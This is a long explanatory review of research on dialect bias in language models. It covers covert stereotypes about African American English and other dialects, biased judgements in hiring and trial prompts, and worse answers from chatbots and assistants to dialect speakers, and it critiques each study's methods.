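Hofmann and colleagues took their adjectives from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Americans picked five words from a list to describe an ethnic group. In 1933, the top five for African Americans were "lazy", "ignorant", "musical", "religious" and "stupid". In a repeat published in 2012, they were "loud", "loyal", "musical", "religious" and "aggressive".

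The researchers tested twelve versions of five language models. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 were small models from 2019 and 2020, before chatbots were common. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were OpenAI's models of 2022 and 2023. The team tested each model in two ways, once with texts in AAE and once with sentences that described a person as Black and contained no dialect. They call the associations from the first test covert stereotypes and those from the second overt stereotypes. The five strongest of each were:

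| Model | Person described as Black (overt) | Text in AAE (covert) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| RoBERTa | passionate, musical, radical, loud, artistic | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| T5 | radical, passionate, musical, artistic, ambitious | dirty, ignorant, rude, stupid, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
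| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

GPT-4 associated Black people with "intelligent" and "brilliant", but it associated people who write in a dialect that many Black people speak with "ignorant". An auditor who only asked it about Black people would have missed the negative association.

The team then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely each model's ranking of the adjectives matched the human lists. Random rankings average about 0.16. For AAE texts, GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 against the 1933 list and 0.23 against the 2012 list, and the second score is not clearly better than chance. The three older models also matched the 1933 list best.

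Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any that experimenters have recorded in people. This is true of the lists they compare, but it doesn't show that models are more prejudiced about AAE than people are. The people in the earlier studies, including those of 1933 and 2012, were asked about a named group and never rated these tweets. When the models were asked about a named group, their answers (the overt stereotypes) were mostly favourable. People might also pick harsher words for the writer of a tweet than for a whole ethnic group.

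Of the five models, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained with human feedback, the preference training described earlier. To measure its effect, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which was trained without it. They scored stereotypes on a scale from −2 for the least favourable adjectives to 2 for the most favourable. Overt stereotypes, the model's associations with Black people, became more favourable, going from −0.22 to 1.05. Covert stereotypes, its associations with AAE, moved only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be chance, so the gap between the two grew. Among the models tested, the larger ones were better at predicting AAE text but had stronger covert stereotypes.

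### Jobs, convictions and sentences

Adjectives are only indirect evidence of how a model would make decisions, so the team replaced them with the names of 84 occupations. The average association with AAE was −0.046, meaning that a job title was typically 4 or 5 per cent less probable after an AAE text than after a standard English one. The jobs that the models associated most with standard English included psychologist, professor and economist. Those they associated most with AAE included cook, soldier, guard, singer, musician and comedian.

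The researchers had prestige ratings for 65 of the occupations from an American survey, on a scale from 1 to 9. Prestige fell by about 0.8 points for each 0.1 increase in a job's association with AAE. The association explained 19 per cent of the variation in prestige, but most of this evidence comes from the oldest models. The researchers couldn't run this analysis on GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface did not return all the probabilities, and for GPT-3.5 alone the relation was too weak to distinguish from chance.

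The researchers also invented trials in which the only evidence was a tweet, presented as the defendant's statement. For each text, they checked whether the model gave "convicted" or "acquitted" the higher probability, after correcting for any general preference the model had for either word. Across all models, 68.7 per cent of the AAE texts led to a conviction, compared with 62.1 per cent of the standard ones. In a second experiment, the prompt described a defendant who had committed first-degree murder, and the model had to choose between a life sentence and a death sentence. It chose death for 27.7 per cent of the AAE texts and 22.8 per cent of the standard ones. The difference appeared in every model except T5, where the base version went against the pattern.

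No court decides cases this way, and Hofmann and colleagues say they oppose such uses of AI. The system convicted 62 per cent of people on the basis of a tweet that contained no evidence. The experiment isolates the effect of dialect when a model has no other information. The effect could be smaller with a real case file in the prompt, but the experiment did not measure by how much.

### Formality and swearing in the paired tweets

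All the paired results depend on the translations. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) argue that these are not good enough for the purpose. An earlier team had paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to turn the AAE tweets into standard English. The team described standard English as the language of formal settings and told the workers to write out acronyms, correct the punctuation and delete emoticons, so the translations differed from the originals in formality as well as dialect.

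The workers also made changes that nobody had asked for. One tweet told somebody to go away with the words "on that note swerve", and its translation reads "I would request you that you stop". Another tweet, which begins "Have you ever noticed ppl say", has no obvious features of AAE. Its translation spells out "people" and replaces "don't" with "do not", so the two versions differ in formality but hardly at all in dialect.

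The removal of swear words is the easiest of these changes to count. Workers were instructed to keep swear words, except the n-word, but many removed them. Harvey and colleagues searched for ten common swear words and found that in over 10 per cent of the pairs, the AAE tweet had more of them than its translation. A model that connects the word "rude" with a tweet full of swearing may therefore be responding to the swearing rather than to the writer's dialect.

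Suppose the association of "rude" with AAE is 0.2, and that it comes entirely from a tenth of the pairs, those where only the AAE tweet has the extra swear word. The log ratio in those pairs would have to average 2, which would make "rude" more than seven times as probable after the AAE version. A swear word could have that effect on "rude", but it is harder to see why it would do the same for "lazy" or for the choice between professor and cook. Formality is the more serious problem because it affects many more of the pairs.

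Hofmann and colleagues tested eight features of AAE one by one, including habitual "be", absent "is" and "are", "ain't", and the spelling of "-ing" as "-in". The model connected all eight more strongly with the 1933 stereotypes than with other adjectives, although the size of the difference varied a lot. Texts with more of the features produced stronger stereotypes. Swearing can't easily explain a response to habitual "be". The researchers also report evidence against two other explanations, that the models react badly to dialects in general or to any departure from standard English.

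Harvey and colleagues suggest that a better comparison would be between AAE tweets and other people's tweets from the same collection, since both are likely to be equally informal. Hofmann and colleagues drew their second, untranslated set of tweets from that collection and found broadly the same stereotypes. This check avoids overly formal translations, but it isn't conclusive on its own because the tweets can differ in topic and perhaps in swearing. Together, the checks make it unlikely that the translations created the whole effect. The translations may well have made it larger, so the direction of the paired-tweet results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

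### Newer models and new texts

The most recent model in that study dates from June 2023, and developers have since replaced all the models it tested several times. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 newer models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The study used 15 short introductions of the "Hi, I'm…" kind and 20 messages expressing annoyance, rather than tweets. Each was written in standard English and then converted to AAE using a list of nine features that doesn't include swearing.

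The models answered yes or no to questions about each text, such as whether the writer was intelligent or hireable. In a separate experiment, the text stayed in standard English and only the writer's first name changed, for example from Emily to Tamika. The table shows how the share of yes answers changed, in percentage points, from standard English to AAE and from white names to Black names.

| Question | AAE instead of standard English | Black name instead of white name |
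|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −77 | −1 |
| Educated speaker? | −69 | −2 |
| Hireable? | −31 | +3 |
| Self-disciplined? | −15 | −6 |

All 19 models gave AAE lower marks for professional tone, education and hireability. Sixteen of them also rated AAE writers less intelligent, by 18 points on average, and 18 rated the annoyed messages more toxic. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had some of the largest gaps. It judged the writer likely to have been in prison for 22 per cent of the AAE introductions and none of the standard ones.

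The names had much smaller effects, and for hireability the direction reversed, with every model slightly favouring the Black names, although no single model's result was large enough to rule out chance. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models against the kind of discrimination that is easiest to check. It is easy to swap Emily for Lakisha in a job application and compare the scores, but few people test the same application rewritten in another dialect. This explanation is a guess, because the study didn't look at how the models were trained, but it is consistent with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models associate different things with Black people than with AAE.

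The largest numbers in the table are the hardest to interpret, because whether a text has a "professional tone" is partly a matter of convention. A person who respects AAE might still say that most employers wouldn't call it professional. Convention doesn't explain the smaller gaps for intelligence and prison. But Törnberg's list of features also includes "gon'" for "going to", "-in'" for "-ing", and "real" before an adjective, all of which make a text more casual. The objection about swearing therefore doesn't apply to this study, but the one about formality partly does. A third version of each introduction, in casual standard English, would have helped.

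### Two texts side by side

Landlords and employers usually have to choose between several applicants. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested whether seeing both dialects at once changes how a model rates them. They gave three models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4o) the same 2,019 pairs of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, arranged in opposites such as intelligence and stupidity or politeness and rudeness. In one condition the model saw each tweet on its own, and in the other it saw the AAE tweet and its translation together.

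The standard tweets got better scores in both conditions. The gap was larger when the model was given both tweets together, and larger still when the prompt named the dialects. In other versions of Llama, presenting both tweets together didn't always increase the gap unless the prompt also named the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues then tried to reduce the differences with fine-tuning, which is extra training.

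Harvey and colleagues' objection applies more strongly here than in the original study, because the model is given the AAE tweet next to its polite translation instead of alone. It can then easily detect that the translation also removes swear words and corrects punctuation, and these changes could partly explain the wider gap.

The result still affects how to read other experiments. Törnberg gave the models texts in random batches of ten, nearly all of which contained both dialects. If models are harsher when they can compare, the gaps in that study may be larger than if the models had judged one text at a time. They may also be closer to what happens when a company gives a model many applications at once. When applicants for a flat are ranked, even a small gap can decide who gets it.

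### Race or prestige

AAE differs from standard English in at least two ways that might affect a model's judgments. People associate it with Black speakers, and schools and employers give it low status. If low status alone is enough to produce a penalty, models should also penalize white speakers of low-status dialects.

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) provide a good test of this in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, because the common stereotypes of these speakers involve farmers and villages. They took 350 articles from the Wikipedia editions in seven varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. Two of the seven are forms of Frisian, which many linguists count as a separate language. GPT-4o translated the articles into standard German, and a native speaker checked and corrected every translation. Encyclopedia articles contain few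 swear words or emoticons, so these pairs avoid the main problems of the tweets.

In the first of two tasks, a model saw a passage by Writer A in dialect and the same passage by Writer B in standard German, in random order. It then had to assign each of ten adjectives to one of the writers. Five of the adjectives fitted the stereotype, such as "illiterate", and five fitted its opposite, such as "scholarly". The score is

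bias = (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite) − 1

If the model gives the dialect writer four "uneducated" words and one "educated" word, and does the reverse for the other writer, the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 1 matches the stereotype perfectly, and 0 means no pattern.

In the second task, the model wrote short profiles of the two writers and then made a decision about them, such as which should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. Each choice that fitted the stereotype scored 1 and each choice against it scored −1, so an average of 0.5 would mean that 75 out of 100 choices fitted the stereotype.

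All ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, showed significant bias against the dialect writers in the adjective task, and their decisions showed the same bias. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the dialect writers jobs that need less education. Germans tend to think of dialect speakers as friendly, the only favourable stereotype in the study, but the models described them as unfriendly in the adjective task, so they didn't simply reproduce German stereotypes. One possible explanation is that the models associate anything bad with the less familiar text. This is close to the general bias against dialect that Hofmann and colleagues had ruled out for AAE, but the two studies used different models and languages, and both could be right.

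Bui and colleagues also found more bias when the prompt only stated that a writer preferred to write in dialect than when it showed a passage in dialect. Both Bui's and Kondapally's teams present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues' finding that naming the group produced compliments. But the results are compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues named a race and the later studies named a dialect. A model can have learned to avoid saying anything bad about Black people without having learned the same about people who write in AAE or Bavarian.

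The German results show that a model can penalise a dialect without any racial association, but race could still add to the penalty for AAE. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University designed a study to separate the effects of dialect and race. Their paper, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, won a best paper award at a conference on AI and ethics in October 2026. The river is the Jordan, where soldiers in the Book of Judges killed the men who pronounced "shibboleth" as "sibboleth".

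Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes how Abdullah and Orji tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in Standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Nigerian Standard English has high status in Nigeria, while Nigerian Pidgin has much less. The models judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate. The researchers compared the probabilities of favourable words such as "reliable" and "trustworthy" with those of unfavourable ones such as "shady" and "unstable", and collected more than half a million scores.

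With only AAE and Standard American English, nobody can tell the effect of race from the effect of status, because both change at once. With four varieties the two explanations predict different things:

| Variety | If only race matters | If only status matters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | no penalty | no penalty |
| Nigerian Standard English | penalty | no penalty |
| AAE | penalty | penalty |
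| Nigerian Pidgin | penalty | penalty |

The results for Nigerian Standard English can therefore help separate the effects of status and race. If its writers do as well as writers of Standard American English, status is the better explanation, and if they do as badly as writers of AAE, race is. A result in between would suggest that both matter. The three housing roles also test whether the bias changes as the relationship becomes more personal.

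Abdullah and Orji found that the models connected different varieties with different stereotypes, but that alone doesn't show how much of the penalty is due to race. Nigerian Standard English differs from the American standard in nationality as well as race, so a model could rate Nigerian writers lower because they are foreign, and the results in the table would look the same as if it had rated them lower because they are Black. Nigerian Pidgin is also much further from standard English than AAE is, so a model may misinterpret a sentence and choose worse words for its writer as a result.

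There is a little more evidence about educated Nigerian English. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba asked GPT-4 to rate news texts for professionalism, each in a Nigerian and a non-Nigerian version. GPT-4 rated the Nigerian versions lower and described some of their local features as errors. The country's national broadcasters use this English, so it has plenty of prestige in Nigeria. But the study used only four texts, too few to support much of a conclusion.

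Speech allows a stricter comparison than translated text, because people with different accents can read out exactly the same words. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI scored speakers in job interviews and tests. American and British speakers got higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script. The British speakers' high scores suggest that the models don't mark down every accent that isn't American.

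Readings of the same script can still differ in speed, pauses and intonation. A test of spoken English may fairly score some of these differences, but scoring them in a job interview is much harder to defend if the employer can understand the applicant. The study supports the idea that models judge people by how they use language, but because it is about sound, it doesn't show how much worse a model judges someone for writing a sentence without "is".

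### From a judgement to an answer

In all these experiments, the researcher asked the model to judge somebody, much as a letting agency does when it uses a model to rank applicants. The evidence is fairly direct for such uses, even though the texts are short and a real application would include an income and references. The second tenant's situation is different because she asks her chatbot how to get her deposit back, and nobody asks it to judge her.

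The association could still affect the answer she gets. A model that connects her grammar with low education might leave out the statute or explain things she already knows, and one that connects it with anger might tell her to calm down. The association might also have no effect, because the request gives the model plenty of other information and the most probable answer is the same for both tenants. Abdullah told Smith that covert bias is in the probabilities a model gives to words rather than in the text it writes, and that ordinary tests of a model's output therefore miss it. If so, a model could do badly in matched guise probing and still give both tenants the same advice.

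Conversely, a model with no stereotypes about the second tenant might still misread "I been paid him" and give her the wrong advice. Matched guise probing would not detect that mistake, because it measures what the model associates with the writer, not whether it interprets her words correctly.

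## Whether dialect speakers get worse answers

Researchers have to look at the chatbot's answers to find out whether the second tenant gets worse advice. An answer can be worse in at least five ways. The chatbot may misread her request, as it might with "I been paid him". It may understand her but get the deadline wrong, or give the right deadline but leave out which court to go to. It may talk down to her. Or it may reply in a kind of English she doesn't use, which bothers some people but not others.

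No single experiment covers all five aspects. The evidence on respect and the language of the reply comes mainly from surveys of native speakers, and the evidence on correctness comes from questions with known answers, such as maths problems. Researchers have studied completeness least, though tests of assistants that carry out tasks come close to measuring it.

### Replies in standard English

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, studied how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replied to ten varieties of English. Two were standard varieties, American and British. The other eight were what the researchers call minoritised varieties, which have less prestige: AAE and the English of India, Ireland, Jamaica, Kenya, Nigeria, Scotland and Singapore. The results are dated because both models are old, but few later studies have asked native speakers what they think of the replies.

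The texts were private letters, tweets, text messages and Reddit posts about daily life, roughly 50 for each variety. Native speakers wrote all of them, though not for a chatbot. In the first study, the researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to reply as if it were the recipient of each message. They chose ten typical features of each variety, and two of the researchers counted these features in the messages and in the replies. Retention is the count in the replies divided by the count in the messages.

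| Variety | Retention | Features in messages | Features in replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% | 295 | 230 |
| Standard British | 72% | 291 | 210 |
| Indian | 16% | 73 | 12 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 44 | 5.5 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 90 | 9 |
| Irish | 4% | 26 | 1 |
| AAE | 3% | 63 | 2 |
| Scottish | 3% | 37 | 1 |
| Singaporean | 3% | 40 | 1 |
| Jamaican | 2% | 51 | 1 |

(The half comes from averaging the two counts.)

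The table shows that GPT-3.5 answered nearly everyone in standard English, but the 78 per cent does not show that it adapted to Americans. The features counted as Standard American English include the "-s" in "that helps", adverbs ending in "-ly", and the word "is" where some other varieties can drop it. Almost any reply in standard English contains these, whatever the message was like. In the AAE messages, the researchers counted about 15 places where the writer had left out a form of "be". They counted none in the replies, which kept only two distinctive AAE words.

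Spelling is better evidence of a preference for American English in particular. Among the messages in Standard British English, 45 per cent had recognisably British spellings and 4 per cent had American ones. Among the replies, about 5 per cent had British spellings and 33 per cent had American ones.

Somewhat newer models show the same pattern. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini 100 six-turn extracts from real conversations in AAE. The models had to identify five grammatical features of AAE and, in a separate task, write the next turn of the conversation. Models that could detect the features did not reliably use them in their own turns.

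A reply in Standard English isn't obviously worse for a dialect speaker. Standard English is fine for advice about a deposit, and one AAE speaker in Fleisig and colleagues' survey was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing AAE. The dialect of the reply matters more when the user wants a text to send or read out as her own, such as a wedding toast.

### What native speakers thought of the replies

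For their second study, Fleisig and colleagues recruited native speakers of each variety through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They selected people by nationality, asked where and with whom they had used the variety, and excluded those who hadn't grown up around it. Each variety had 14 raters on average. Prolific operates mostly in richer countries, so the speakers of Nigerian or Jamaican English, for example, had generally moved abroad.

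Each person read twelve messages in their own variety, along with the model's replies, and rated each reply from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Six of the replies came from GPT-3.5 with no special instructions. For these six, the ratings for the eight minoritised varieties compared with those for the two standard ones as follows.

| Quality of the reply | Difference from standard varieties |
|---|---|
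| Demeaning | 25% higher |
| Stereotyping | 19% higher |
| Condescending | 15% higher |
| Understanding of the message | 9% lower |
| Natural | 8% lower |
| Respectful | 10% higher |

All these differences were statistically significant. They appear to be relative differences between average ratings, although Fleisig and colleagues don't state the base. If so, a 25 per cent increase in demeaning content would raise an average rating of 1.6 for the standard varieties to 2.0 for the others, a rise of 0.4 points on the five-point scale. If the 25 per cent referred to the length of the scale instead, the gap would be a whole point. The retention figures are simple shares, so the gap between 78 and 3 per cent is 75 percentage points.

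Each rater judged replies to only one variety, so the comparison is between, for example, Jamaicans reading replies to Jamaican letters and Americans reading replies to Reddit posts. If the Jamaicans use the scale differently, or if letters draw more awkward replies than posts about travel do, a gap would appear even if the model treated everyone alike. The two standard groups differed by more than a quarter of a point on demeaning content, which is not small compared with the gap in the example. The exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the results, which is believable because raters of all eight minoritised varieties found the replies more condescending than raters of the standard varieties did.

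AAE did better than the average for the eight varieties. Its speakers did not find the replies more stereotyping than speakers of standard English did, and their ratings for demeaning content were among the lowest of the eight. They did find the replies less natural. Fleisig and colleagues were surprised, given how strongly models of that period associated AAE with bad traits in matched guise probing. They suggest OpenAI may have worked on AAE specifically, but they had no way to check. The two findings are compatible because a model's associations need not show in its replies.

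The higher score for respect seems to conflict with the score for condescension. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that people may perceive standard English as respectful in itself. A stiff, polite reply to a chatty message could easily be both respectful and condescending.

### When the model imitates the user

If replies in standard English seem unnatural, an obvious remedy is to tell the model to write as the user does. The raters' other six replies tested this. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote three, after being told to match the sender's dialect, formality and tone.

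When GPT-3.5 imitated the minoritised varieties, its ratings for stereotyping rose by 10 per cent and its ratings for understanding fell by 6 per cent. GPT-4's imitations were rated 10 per cent higher than GPT-3.5's for understanding and also seemed warmer and friendlier, but their stereotyping ratings were 14 per cent higher. If these percentages are relative, the two stereotyping increases multiply (1.10 × 1.14 ≈ 1.25), so stereotyping ratings were about a quarter higher for GPT-4's imitations than for GPT-3.5's normal responses.

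The raters' comments suggest why GPT-4 improved on understanding but got worse on stereotyping. One Singaporean complained of "super exaggerated Singlish", and another thought the replies did not sound like a typical Singaporean. People who speak a dialect use its features only some of the time, where they fit. A model that has to display the dialect may overuse the conspicuous ones and turn the reply into an impression of the user. A better model can do a more recognisable impression, which would make its replies seem more stereotyped even if it understood the user better.

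Limited training on the rarer dialects can't be the whole explanation. When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 in the imitation task, stereotyping ratings rose by 39 per cent for the standard varieties, much more than for the others. Americans and Britons apparently disliked having their style copied too. The gap between the groups shrank only because the replies to standard English had become worse, so an audit that measured only the gap would have wrongly recorded an improvement.

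GPT-4 wrote only imitations in this study, so the ratings don't show how well it served dialect speakers by default.

### Shopping questions in five dialects

Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, the shopping chatbot in Amazon's app, on questions that have correct answers, such as whether a jacket can go in the washing machine. They collected 30 questions that Amazon had suggested or that shoppers had asked, including "Where is my order?" and "What do I need to make a souffle?"

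They translated the questions with Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites standard English using fixed rules. The rules come from an atlas in which 84 linguists recorded how common 235 grammatical features are in 51 varieties of English. The program produced versions in AAE and in Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. The researchers then made each version messier in three steps, first removing the capitals, then removing the punctuation, and finally adding typing errors such as doubled or swapped letters. Thirty questions in six varieties, including standard English, and at four levels of messiness made 720 prompts, which the researchers typed into the app by hand.

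The study counted two kinds of poor answer, unsure and incorrect. An answer was unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it had no access to the information. It was incorrect if it contained a factual error or, for a question about a particular product, did not point to the relevant text on the product's page. In one incorrect answer, after a typing error turned "OLED TVs" into "Olde TVs", Rufus said these were known for their vintage aesthetic.

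Rufus answered questions in African American English, Indian English and Singaporean English incorrectly significantly more often than questions in standard English. It also gave more unsure answers to questions in Indian and Singaporean English. Typing errors worsened the answers, especially for questions in dialect. Rufus could often work out a misspelt question in standard English but failed on the same question in a dialect. With typing errors included, the gap in incorrect answers remained significant for Singaporean English.

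Appalachian and Chicano English did not differ significantly from standard English on either measure. The Chicano English result is weak evidence, because the atlas lists few common features for that dialect and many of the "translated" questions were identical to the originals.

Missing forms of the verb "be" accounted for many of the failures. When a question about a particular product contained the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly 6 times out of 108 (6 per cent). When the verb was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?", it failed 25 times out of 36 (69 per cent), searching for other jackets instead of answering. Leaving out the verb is ordinary grammar in AAE and Singaporean English. It also makes the question look like the keywords people type into a shop's search box, which may be why Rufus ran a search.

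A gap of 63 percentage points is very large, but it is based on only six questions about six products, in several versions each, so it doesn't show that Rufus failed two thirds of AAE speakers. The finding is still useful because it gives the developers a specific fault to fix. An average over all 720 prompts would have made the problem look milder and hidden its cause.

### Reasoning problems in AAE

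Rufus was a specialised product, whereas general chatbots have to answer harder questions. The main test of such questions in dialect is ReDial, a set of 1,216 paired problems. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, took the problems from seven existing tests of programming, logic, maths and planning. In a planning problem, a model might be given the steps in making a video game, how long each takes and which must come first, and have to work out the shortest possible total time.

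Thirteen AAE speakers rewrote the problems, and those who rewrote the programming tasks had a background in computer science. Other AAE speakers checked whether the rewrites sounded natural. People who don't speak AAE then checked that the numbers and conditions had not changed, with GPT-4o as an additional check. Every problem has a known answer, so nobody has to judge the quality of a reply.

The table gives the percentage of problems that some of the models solved in late 2024, without any instruction to reason step by step.

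| Model | Standard English | AAE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | −2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | −11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | −6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | −0.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8 | 27.4 | −11.4 |

Across all the models, the average fell from 59.7 to 52.9 per cent, a relative drop of 11 per cent. Llama 3 8B was the only model with no significant drop.

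GPT-4o's large gap comes mostly from planning, where its score fell from 78 to 31 per cent. Planning problems make up about a fifth of the set, so they account for about 9 of the 11.6 points. When GPT-4o was prompted to think step by step, its planning score in AAE rose to 66 per cent and the overall gap shrank to 4.3 points, so it could evidently follow most of these AAE problems when it worked through them. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, had an even smaller gap.

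Lin and colleagues also examined the errors. In one case, GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" in an AAE prompt as a general remark and missed the instruction to give the function that name. The tests call the function by name, so an otherwise correct program can fail, and the results then count a misunderstood request as a failure to write code.

Unfamiliarity explains only part of the gap. Perplexity is a standard measure of how unpredictable a model finds a text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would be choosing between at each step. Llama 3.1 70B had a perplexity of 9.4 on the standard problems and 17.5 on the AAE ones. When the researchers added typing errors to the standard problems until they were as unpredictable as the AAE ones, the larger models tested still did worse on AAE.

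The pairs don't isolate dialect perfectly, however. The AAE version of one programming task begins its description of the problem with "Aight, Listen" and adds "yeah?" and "feel me?", which makes it much chattier than the original. It also explains one of the worked examples ("ain't none of 'em numbers close enough"), which the original gives without explanation. Chattiness could lower the model's score and the extra explanation could raise it, and ReDial has no casual standard English version that would separate these effects from the effect of AAE. When it answered directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved more of the programming tasks in AAE (81 per cent) than in standard English (77 per cent).

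### The same problems on newer models

*The Dialect Tax* repeated the test in 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.5. The table shows the gaps in percentage points when the models reasoned step by step. A minus sign means a lower score in AAE, and the last column is the unweighted average of the four tasks.

| Model | Programming | Logic | Maths | Planning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −3.2 | −3.6 | −2.0 | −3.5 | −3.1 |
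| GPT-5.5 Mini | −2.6 | −7.2 | −2.7 | −1.4 | −3.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −3.2 | +0.9 | −3.7 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −6.7 | −4.7 | −4.6 | −0.9 | −4.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.0 | −4.4 | −2.0 | −11.1 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | −6.1 | +0.3 | −11.3 | −5.8 | −5.7 |
| Qwen 3 (larger) | −1.6 | −6.1 | −3.7 | −6.3 | −4.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | −2.6 | −5.5 | −3.6 | +5.8 | −1.5 |

GPT-5.5 solved 91.1 per cent of the standard problems and 88.0 per cent of the AAE ones. When instructed not to reason step by step, it scored nearly 30 points lower on both, but the gap was similar at 3.7 points. Every model scored lower overall in AAE under both conditions.

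The entries for single tasks are less reliable. GPT-5.5's two-point gap in maths, for example, is 6 problems out of 300. Some small gaps are also misleading. Gemma 3 12B solved only 3 per cent of the planning problems in standard English, so it could not do much worse in AAE.

Most of the drop from GPT-4o's gap of 11.6 points to GPT-5.5's 3.1 seems to have come with reasoning, because o1 already had a gap of only 2.6 points in 2024. Little seems to have changed since. The comparison is inexact because the two tests differ. The newer one weights the four tasks equally and requires planning answers in seconds, which makes that task harder. The researchers also corrected errors they found in ReDial, including questions in which "sequence" had turned into "python_function". They tidied the grammar of some original problems as well, which might have widened the gap slightly if they didn't do the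 same for the AAE versions.

The gap is small enough that faulty rewriting could explain some of it. Three per cent of 1,200 problems is 36, so the gap would appear if 36 rewrites had lost a condition or become ambiguous. The earlier checks make that many faults unlikely but don't rule them out. Having AAE speakers solve both versions would test this directly. If they scored the same on both, the rewriting could not explain the gap.

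### Email assistants

Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, tested assistants on practical tasks rather than self-contained problems. The assistants answered questions from a user's old emails or carried out office tasks with software tools. The main model was GPT-5.6 Terra, and the researchers used Multi-VALUE to put the requests into four varieties of English. In the table, an asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5 per cent level.

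| Variety | Questions about old emails | Multi-step conversations | Email tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the original request | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indian | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singaporean | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |

The middle column is the closest these studies come to measuring completeness, because a conversation counts as a success only if the assistant takes every necessary action and no wrong one. There are only 50 conversations, so the 14.7-point difference for Indian English amounts to about seven conversations. Five of the twelve differences are not significant, and one is exactly zero.

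Chen and colleagues didn't correct for making many comparisons, but they found seven significant results in twelve comparisons, where chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. Concise, calm and grammatical rewrites of the email questions in standard English all scored within half a point of the originals, so rewording alone didn't cause the drop either. Casual standard English scored one point lower, which was not significant, while the dialects scored three points lower on average. This comparison, which ReDial lacks, suggests that grammar matters more here than informality. The assistant usually found the right email even when the question was in dialect, but could still answer incorrectly.

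A language model checked that each rewrite still asked for the same thing. The researchers checked 120 rewrites themselves and agreed completely about the meaning, but all 120 were changes of style rather than dialect.

Success in the multi-step conversations fell by 22.4 points when the user only hinted at what they wanted, a larger drop than for any of the dialects. It fell by 13.9 points when requests were formal. In both cases, the assistant mostly failed to take actions it should have taken, and did not take more wrong actions.

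Chen and colleagues also report the clearest contrary result in this literature. They ran the email questions and the multi-step conversations on two more models, with eight dialect comparisons per model. Scores dropped significantly in six comparisons for GPT-5.6 Terra, four for GPT-5.4 mini and none for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. Kimi scored 90.2 and 39.3 per cent on the original requests, so it was weaker overall, but its performance apparently varied less with dialect. A test of this size could have missed small gaps. Still, the result is evidence that not every current model has a large dialect penalty, and that a better model doesn't automatically have a smaller one.

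### Generated dialect and real dialect

Harvey's and Chen's teams both used dialect text that no speaker had written. Multi-VALUE makes it easy to test many dialects, and its rules come from linguists, whereas language models tend to exaggerate the dialects they imitate. But any generated text can make the gap in answer quality look larger or smaller than it is.

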